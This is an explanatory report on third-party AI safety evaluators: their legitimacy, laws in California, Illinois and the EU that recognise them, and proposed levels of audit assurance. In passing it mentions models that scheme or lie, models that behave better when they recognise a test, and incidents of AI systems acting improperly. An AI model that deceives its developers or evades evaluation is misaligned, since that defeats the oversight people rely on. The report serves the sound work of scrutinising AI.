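# The legitimacy of third-party AI safety evaluators with regulators, auditors, investors and users

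## What are third-party AI safety evaluators, and what makes one legitimate?

A third-party AI safety evaluator is an organisation outside an AI lab that tests the lab's models or reviews its safety practices. AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Labs also test their own models, but regulators, customers, investors and the public cannot see most of what goes on inside a lab, and they have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own models. An outside evaluator can help them only if they accept its judgement, which is a separate matter from whether its tests are good.

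### What evaluators do

Most of an evaluator's work is testing. Researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Others check for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying or acting outside the task. If tests show that a model is good at hacking, the developer can make it refuse hacking requests from the general public. If they show that it lies, the developer can disclose this or postpone the release.

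Evaluators also review labs' arguments that their models are safe enough. Labs now write risk reports explaining why they think a model's risks are acceptable, and someone outside the lab has to check whether the evidence supports that conclusion. METR (2026) did this for one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR published a review, then updated it to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and promised a further update if the public version differed in ways that mattered to its opinions. This kind of review is getting harder. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote on METR's behalf that labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on nuances of how they trained a model and developed its safeguards, so METR needs staff who might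 otherwise work at a lab.

An evaluator may also investigate an incident or check whether a lab is keeping its promises. Both require more than a copy of the model, because much of the evidence is in internal records and employees' memories. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists both among the things evaluators could do if they worked inside a lab with access like an employee's.

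### Who they are

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has pushed for legislation on outside verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for testing how much work models can do on their own, particularly AI research. Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests models' capabilities in biology. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test some models before the labs release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,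 2026) credits both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Some evaluators are commercial firms, such as the consulting company Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models through its specialist AI business, Faculty.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

People often use these words interchangeably. Suppose a lab says its model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help growing a dangerous virus.

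An evaluator writes a thousand such requests, sends them to the model, and reports that the model refused 940. The reader then interprets this measurement.

An auditor starts with the lab's statement and a written standard, which might require the lab to measure refusals on the model version that customers use. The auditor reviews the lab's records, repeats some of the tests, and signs an opinion that other people can rely on about whether the statement is accurate and the lab met the standard.

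A certifier issues a certificate if the evaluation result is favourable. The certificate expires on a set date and can be withdrawn before then. A hospital that wants to buy the model can then check for the certificate instead of reading the report.

An audit needs an agreed standard, and a certificate also needs a body with recognised authority to grant and revoke it. Frontier AI (the field's usual name for the most capable systems) has little of either. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. So most outside work on these models is evaluation or review of an argument, even where a pledge or press release uses the word "auditor". Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to mean a systematic, evidence-based examination that can provide more or less assurance. They say that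 auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them at the level they call the peak of current practice.

### Three grounds for acceptance

The standard account of why people accept an organisation comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper by the norms and beliefs of some group. An evaluator can therefore have legitimacy with one audience and lack it with another. Suchman distinguished pragmatic, moral and cognitive forms of legitimacy.

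An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when its audience accepts it out of self-interest. A business that wants to use a frontier model rarely has the staff to test it. Brundage and colleagues argue that such businesses could rely on shared independent assessments, and that insurers could get the data they need to write cover from the same assessments. (Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, which would gain from that demand.) The lab also benefits if the evaluator finds a fault before it causes a costly incident. But these interests differ, so acceptance by one audience may not extend to another. An insurer wants figures it can use to price a policy, while a regulator may need a clear answer before a release date, and a lab might value an evaluator for being quick and undemanding.

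Moral legitimacy depends on whether the audience thinks the organisation does the right thing in the right way, regardless of what the audience gains. People judge the organisation's results, its procedures, and whether it is the right sort of organisation for the job. METR appeals to moral legitimacy when it says that it has not accepted payment from labs for running evaluations, and when it publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. Moral legitimacy is harder for Accenture to establish because it has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation partnership addressed the potential conflict.

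SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, shows how an evaluator can protect its credibility when conditions are poor. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the public release, but it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and published all of this, so readers know how much weight to give its findings.

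Cognitive legitimacy is the deepest form and the one evaluators have least of. An organisation has it when people understand what it is and take its existence for granted. Financial auditors have it, because investors complain about particular audits but do not ask why a listed company has an auditor. AI evaluators are far from this. In autumn 2026, a national broadcaster still had to explain to its audience what an evaluation was. Common reporting rules such as AEF-1 may help over time, since people more easily accept a familiar kind of document. But gaining this legitimacy too early is risky, because an audience that takes evaluators for granted will stop asking how they reached their conclusions, and their methods are not yet good enough to go unquestioned.

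An organisation can have some of the three forms of legitimacy without the others. Corporate buyers are familiar with firms like Accenture, and that probably matters more to them than METR's refusal of fees, while a safety researcher would probably give more weight to the refusal.

### Trusted, right, or deserving of trust

Even an evaluator that everybody trusts can be wrong, and the state of the science makes this a real possibility. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings of the test. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so an honest and competent evaluator could report good behaviour that disappears once the model is in use. But Mallen also said there is fairly strong evidence that current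 systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

An evaluator can also be right and have no effect. UK AISI has no power to require changes to a model or block a release, so the lab decides whether to act on its warnings. In the cases Brundage and colleagues describe, the labs did act.

Audiences rely on an evaluator's legitimacy because they usually cannot check the accuracy of its findings themselves. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing its systems, using internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic removed a good deal of material before publication. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work. Readers then have to judge METR instead of the evidence,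 based on who pays it, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it has published unwelcome findings before. These are reasonable signs of reliability, but they don't prove that the analysis is accurate.

Political philosophers often use "legitimacy" to mean that a body deserves the acceptance it has. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the word in this sense. It grades six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing, based on whether they offer public reasons for their decisions that the people subject to those decisions could reasonably accept. It grades the labs' voluntary safety commitments as "failing" because no legislature or public deliberation authorised them, and the labs themselves write the commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results. It grades UK AISI as "strained" because a minister created it without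 legislation, its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, and bias and discrimination fell outside its scope. Neither grade depends on how many people trust the labs or the Institute.

These grades call for some caution because Rost made all of them himself, using his own framework, and he offers the patterns he finds as hypotheses for other raters to test. His question is also about public reasons, but his case against the voluntary commitments rests mostly on their lack of democratic authorisation. These are separate issues, since a lab could publish excellent reasons that no parliament had voted on. A vote isn't enough by his standard either, because he also grades the EU's AI Act as "strained", even though he considers it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world.

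The objection still matters for evaluators. METR works at the invitation of labs, without a mandate from voters or a parliament. This is not much of a problem as long as METR publishes findings for other people to weigh, since its opinion binds nobody. If labs came to need METR's approval to release a model, Rost's complaint about the labs would apply to METR too, however careful its work. Suchman's definition of legitimacy is useful for describing how regulators and investors behave, and Rost's for asking whether they should behave that way.

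### What the lab and the evaluator give each other

Labs have given evaluators access largely by choice. The fullest statement of their reasons is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, on its members' practices. The report gives three functions for these assessments.

Confirmation means checking the lab's own work. Assessors may rerun the lab's tests, which can reveal coding errors or results that change when someone rewords a prompt. They may examine whether a test measures what the lab claims, such as whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. They may also look for gaps in the reasoning that led from test results to a release decision, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

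Robustness means testing the lab's safety claim with methods the assessor chose, including attempts to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would. The claim is better supported if the assessor reaches the same conclusion using different methods.

Supplementation means providing the lab with expertise or staff it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the lab's internal use. This is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to scrutiny. An outsider who reads that a lab "worked with third parties" cannot tell which of the three took place.

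The Frontier Model Forum also makes it fairly clear that developers remain in charge. They engage assessors when, and as deeply as, they expect to be most useful, and should share only the minimum information assessors need. Outside assessment supplements internal processes rather than replacing them. The Forum also says that sufficiently independent teams inside the company may carry out some of the open-ended assessments, which stretches the meaning of "third party" considerably.

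Behind these technical reasons, the lab is trading access for credibility. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it shows that information to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. The public then accepts conclusions from the evaluator that it would not accept from Anthropic. This credibility also has commercial value, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's November analysis came out.

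In return, the evaluator gets the access it needs to do the work and the standing that comes with it. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and says that these companies have provided access and free use of their models. METR relies on donations for funding, but according to NPR, it has disclosed that such benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the labs.

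Labs have the stronger position in this exchange. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A lab can usually find another evaluator or do without one, while an evaluator that loses access loses much of its reason to exist. The lab's power is limited because an evaluation adds to its credibility only if the evaluator could have found against it. METR's November analysis is modest evidence that an evaluator can do so. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while the company's chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the finding was not hostile, but a company in full control of the message might not have chosen it.

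### From a minor role to the centre of policy

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described the field as at an early stage, with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues observed that most third-party assessments still relied on publicly available information and products.

This changed within about ten weeks, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers had not expected. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 18 September Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture, in which each company expects to invest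 at least $1 billion over five years. At the end of the month President Trump unveiled a document signed by executives of six companies. It signalled that the government would not regulate AI for now, and it included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the access was less than Altman had promised.

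The Trump administration has encouraged AI labs to police themselves on safety, as ETV Bharat notes, and until now most of what the public knew about AI's risks came from the companies that build it. Third-party evaluators have begun doing some of the work a regulator might have done, before most of the people who will rely on them have decided what evidence they would need to believe the evaluators.

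## What do governments require before they recognise an evaluator?

A government recognises an evaluator when it gives that evaluator's findings a legal standing that other findings lack. To do this, it must decide who designates evaluators, what they must prove, which companies must use one, and what happens after a bad finding. Governments' answers differ so much that an evaluator could qualify under one law and fail under another. California has created a way to recognise evaluators but doesn't require any lab to hire one, while Illinois requires the largest labs to hire an auditor but has no official list of who qualifies.

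Most American law on recognising evaluators comes from the states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. In early December 2026 neither California's laws nor Illinois's had taken effect, so neither state had yet shown how recognition works in practice.

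### California's designation and register

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates the legal category of independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending a designation. The first designations could come well after that deadline.

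An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and reaches its conclusions free from the control of the company it examines. An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Grounds for losing the designation will include misrepresentation, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

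Using an IVO is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. An audit helps a company a little in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

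The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Earlier versions of the bill offered labs much more. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated the private bodies for three years at a time, and those bodies could have withdrawn certification from models that fell below their requirements. A developer with a certified model would also have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume it had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature dropped all three provisions. Dropping the presumption spares injured people from having to rebut it when the defendant has paid for a certificate, but it also removes labs' main reason to buy one.

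The second law, AB 1405, is closer to a trade register. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. A covered audit checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so the term probably excludes most of the capability testing that METR and SecureBio do. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to file their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The law doesn't test auditors' competence before they register. The state relies instead on rules of conduct and complaints from the public, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

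Some of these rules would restrict current practice. An auditor may not examine a system or process that it materially designed for the client, so an evaluator that helped a lab build a safety test could not later audit that test. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the lab with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law forbids this only while the person is working on the audit. This loosens the rule considerably, because labs and evaluators compete for the same few people.

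Licensed accountants have an easier route because the law treats those who follow their own professional standards as meeting its independence and reporting rules. California's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. METR has no existing profession whose standards and oversight it could rely on in this way. The register will also cost money. An agency estimated $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

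### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that California left out. The act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets this definition if that is later.

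The lab picks the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. No agency checks any of this in advance. If the attorney general thought an auditor unqualified, they could presumably argue that the lab had failed to obtain the audit the law requires, and a judge might then be the first official to decide what competence means.

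The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest" either. A court might read the term narrowly, as owning shares, and let a firm like Accenture audit Anthropic, even though Accenture both evaluates Anthropic's models and promotes the company's products. California's broader wording excludes auditors with any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

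The audit is also narrower than its name suggests. The auditor reports whether the lab has substantially complied with the relevant section of the Act, describes any material deviations and assesses the lab's internal controls. That section requires the lab to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the lab writes the framework and sets its own danger thresholds, so a lab that always follows lax thresholds could receive a cleaner report than one that sometimes misses strict thresholds.

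A bad report does not automatically trigger a penalty. Within 30 days the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The attorney general can then sue over the underlying breach, including a lab's failure to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

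The law firm Cooley warns clients in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege in the audit. This is ordinary legal advice, but a lab that takes it too far could end up with an auditor who writes down as little as possible.

California and New York already required large labs to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires them to undergo an audit, which the other two states do not. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the framework that the three states share as the basis for a de facto national standard.

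### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bill

Connecticut has started with a smaller scheme. An omnibus law passed in May 2026 created a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies take part voluntarily and that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a clearer reward than SB 813 does, though courts can still find them liable.

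The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license IVOs. It would also require the largest developers to undergo an assessment by an IVO every six months to verify that they were mitigating catastrophic risks. The IVOs would report to federal overseers, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The Act was still a bill in October, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American legislation. If it passed, Illinois could accept compliance with it instead of with the state's own Act, provided that the federal requirements, including the audit, were at least substantially equivalent.

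Other states are considering similar schemes. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful there. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for verifiers, which the attorney general could revoke if a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

### The European Union

The first of the EU's two separate arrangements is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the Code as evidence that regulators have accepted the value of outside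 assessment.

A lab can go without an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when it shows that the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model with respect to the risk in question. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint one. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable in a field with only a few dozen organisations, but it lets the lab judge whether any of them was qualified. The lab has to justify the absence of an evaluator to the European Commission's AI Office, which limits abuse.

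Under the Code, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. The lab appoints the evaluator, as in Illinois.

The second arrangement takes that choice away from the lab. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself when a company has not supplied enough information to assess its compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks. It may demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint experts to do the evaluation. These experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work objectively. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, order a model off the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date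 for the Commission's enforcement powers over these models.

Article 92 experts have the firmest legal standing of any evaluators described here. But the Commission appoints them for a particular investigation, so their role is quite different from that of an evaluator that tests every major model before release.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026, which executives of six AI companies signed, includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The word "or" means that one company could keep the promise by obtaining a signed audit opinion, and another by letting an outsider run a few tests.

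The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty. Each company can decide whom to hire, what to show them and what to do about an unwelcome finding, and the government cannot penalise a company for breaking the promise itself. The Illinois Act may give the accord slightly more force, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A lab that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could violate that Act.

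| Scheme and status | Who designates or chooses the evaluator | Main criteria | Who must use one | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813; enacted, criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency designates | Expertise, stated methods, independence | Nobody | No set consequence; an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
| California AB 1405; enacted, registration compulsory from 2029 | Auditor registers; client chooses | Disclosure and rules of conduct | Nobody, but anyone conducting a covered audit must register | Auditor reports deficiencies to the client; no set penalty |
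| Illinois SB 315; enacted, audits from 2028 | Lab chooses | Competence, no financial interest, fee not tied to result | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Redacted report published; attorney general may sue over the breach |
| Connecticut pilot; enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five | Expertise; assessment against state-set risk standards | Nobody | Company does not gain the evidentiary support that verification brings |
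| FRONTIER AI Act; federal bill | Department of Commerce licenses | Federal licence | Largest frontier developers, every six months | IVO reports to federal overseers |
| EU Code of Practice; voluntary, published 2025 | Lab chooses | Expertise, testing experience, information security | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with two exceptions | Lab weighs it in its risk decision and reports to the AI Office |
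| EU AI Act, Article 92; in law | European Commission appoints | Expertise, independence from AI providers, objectivity | Any general-purpose AI provider under investigation | Commission can require changes, order withdrawal or impose fines |
| White House accord; voluntary | Lab chooses | None that the government can enforce | The six signatories, by promise only | No legal consequence under the accord |

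### The case for licensed private verifiers

The IVO laws draw on an older idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching the required outcome, and the government takes away the licence of any that falls short. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the reasoning is that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the labs do, and that rules written in advance go out of date. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar arrangement, which he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

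In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom reports that Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first because clients cannot tell which evaluators are able to do the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argued that someone must also supervise the evaluators, because people will always suspect an evaluator whose client pays it. These are good reasons to want some form of official recognition, but Brown and Sullivan work in an industry that would grow if governments provided it.

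No enacted American law fully follows Hadfield's design, which depends on developers having to buy oversight from providers licensed by the government. SB 813 provides for licensing but doesn't make developers buy oversight, while the Illinois Act makes them buy it but doesn't license the providers. The FRONTIER AI Act would do both, so it is the closest to a real test of her proposal.

### Capture and delay

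AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually select and pay the verifiers that certify them. Competition among verifiers might then reward leniency, because a developer has reason to choose the least demanding one. Payment by developers also raises problems of independence, but letting them choose would be a problem even if someone else paid.

Under Hadfield's model, the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. For that to work, officials must be able to recognise a lenient assessment, but the argument for private verifiers began from the premise that officials know too little. They may not need to know as much as a lab, since they could compare verifiers' results or send a second team to repeat some of the work. But they would need capable technical staff, which is one of the things the model was supposed to make unnecessary. There is no direct evidence on how this would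 turn out for AI, so the warning comes from other industries. Koivula and Tlaie cite the best-known case, in which Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees.

Kalkar and colleagues worry about a different kind of capture, in which labs shape the questions that evaluators ask. They observe that most of the schemes concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risk, and argue that this neglects the more common harms that arise when hospitals, employers or public agencies use AI. They also report that a draft bill Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators could be formally independent and still work on an agenda set by the labs.

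This criticism applies more to the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER AI Act than to Connecticut's pilot or SB 813, which is not limited to catastrophic risks. The wider remit that Kalkar and colleagues want would also bring more work to evaluation firms such as Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury founded. Their point about people is stronger. Qualified evaluators are few and often share professional networks and ideas about risk with lab staff, so a verifier might fail to challenge a lab's assumptions because it shares them. A licence and a conflict-of-interest policy would do little to prevent this.

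David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticises this approach from the other side, arguing that it amounts to a slow licensing agency. He is wrong about the enacted state laws, which license or register verifiers, or require audits of companies. None of them makes a lab wait for a verifier's approval before releasing a model. Illinois requires labs to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model, but the labs write it themselves.

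The complaint is more plausible as a prediction. California has given its agency more than a year just to write criteria, and if a federal law required every large lab to use a licensed IVO, a shortage of them could delay releases. Legislators might also come to make a favourable assessment a condition of release. For now, these slow schemes are more likely to weaken oversight than to delay products, since a lab can release several models between annual audits.

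### What a designation can give

Access is probably the most valuable thing a law can give an evaluator. METR works inside labs because the labs have invited it. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes, although the lab may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The lab can still hire a different auditor the following year, but that auditor will have the same right.

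Designation can also bring customers and legal protection. From 2029, California will reserve some audit work for registered auditors, and in Connecticut an approved IVO will be able to offer clients a benefit in court. Fathom argues that uncertainty about who is liable when an approved system causes harm discourages evaluators from entering the field. A federal discussion draft of June 2026, the forerunner of the FRONTIER AI Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection would certainly attract evaluators, but it would also cover careless work.

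Government recognition cannot guarantee that an evaluator's findings are correct. California's AB 1405 requires the agency to publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement of the auditor, and SB 813 requires one stating that publishing criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. Recognition also doesn't make an evaluator's findings valid for every use of a model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, because a model that drafts emails safely may still be a poor judge of job applicants.

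A legislature also cannot create accepted auditing standards just by requiring auditors to follow them. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Financial auditors have such standards, but as Cooley notes, an AI auditor has to assess judgements about catastrophic risk and whether a lab's safeguards work. Legislators have left auditors and evaluation researchers to decide what counts as competent work on those questions.

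## What do auditors and evaluation researchers count as sound work?

Audits in all established fields must meet much the same requirements. The auditor must be competent, measure the client against a stated standard, gather enough evidence, use a method that someone else could retrace, and give an opinion no stronger than the evidence supports. People who want to audit AI labs mostly accept these requirements but have few agreed ways of meeting them.

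### The professional requirements

Auditing a lab takes knowledge of AI testing, information security and corporate governance, a combination that is hard to find in a single organisation. Brundage and colleagues expect audit firms to fill the gaps by subcontracting or forming consortia. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) point out in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that third-party auditors working under US Federal Aviation Administration certification must complete training in the aerospace industry's quality-management system, which gives clients a qualification to look for. AI auditors have no equivalent, although the European Commission has consulted experts on what qualifications to require of external evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice.

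The standard defines what would count as a failure in an audit. For AI labs, it could come from law, industry best practice or a lab's own safety policy.

The evidence has to match the scope of the claim. Aerospace auditors test a whole system when a fault could lie in the whole system. By the same rule, testing a model alone can't support a claim about a product that adds web search, memory and permission to run code.

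Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to make their method traceable by recording a plan before testing begins. The plan would cover the question, the model version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators could change it later if they documented why, and their reports would separate planned tests from exploratory work. Without such a plan, an evaluator could run 40 tests, report only the three most striking results, and mislead readers without writing anything false.

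Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid audit finding, so that nobody gets a clean report by withholding information. They describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithm, failed to give the state's auditor general complete and timely data. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

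### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which auditors verify a lab's safety and security claims, such as how much computing power it used in training, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits cover risks from deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence.

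The proposal treats the whole company as the main thing to audit. This is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the lab's overall risk. For example, an auditor may approve the public model while staff use a more dangerous one internally. Or the lab may loosen a filter the week after the audit, so customers no longer use the configuration that was tested. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still carry out a harmful task when software breaks the task into harmless-looking steps. And a lab may protect its public service well but store the model itself carelessly, so a thief could run a copy without safeguards.

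### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can't rule out all of these errors in every audit, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels rank how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the lab is, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are very poor.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, a small team examines one system. The team can send requests to several versions of the model, see the model's written reasoning, and switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The lab supplies an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about training, which the auditors largely take at face value. They can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the lab's policies and its documents. The proposal's sample conclusion is that a three-week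 evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede that some professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit. Such work also fits poorly with their own definition of an audit, since a team that relies on the lab's statements doesn't have very deep access.

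At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gathered themselves. They see part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the lab allocated computing power, and the full safety case, the lab's structured argument that a system is safe. They repeat a sample of the lab's tests, interview staff about how decisions are actually made, and check that the model they tested is the one customers receive. They can then conclude that the lab's results are sound and that it followed its release procedure. This work can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the lab isn't actively deceiving them.

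METR's November 2026 analysis of Anthropic used some of the kinds of evidence that AAL-2 calls for, but it was not an audit because it did not check a safety claim or compare Anthropic's practices with a standard.

At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, auditors have full access to every model, the training data and internal communications about safety, and may examine any process or decision. They also account for how the lab uses its computing power. A large secret training run would show up as missing capacity, so the auditors could conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. Someone other than the lab must pay the auditors. They could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as the lab compromising the monitoring equipment.

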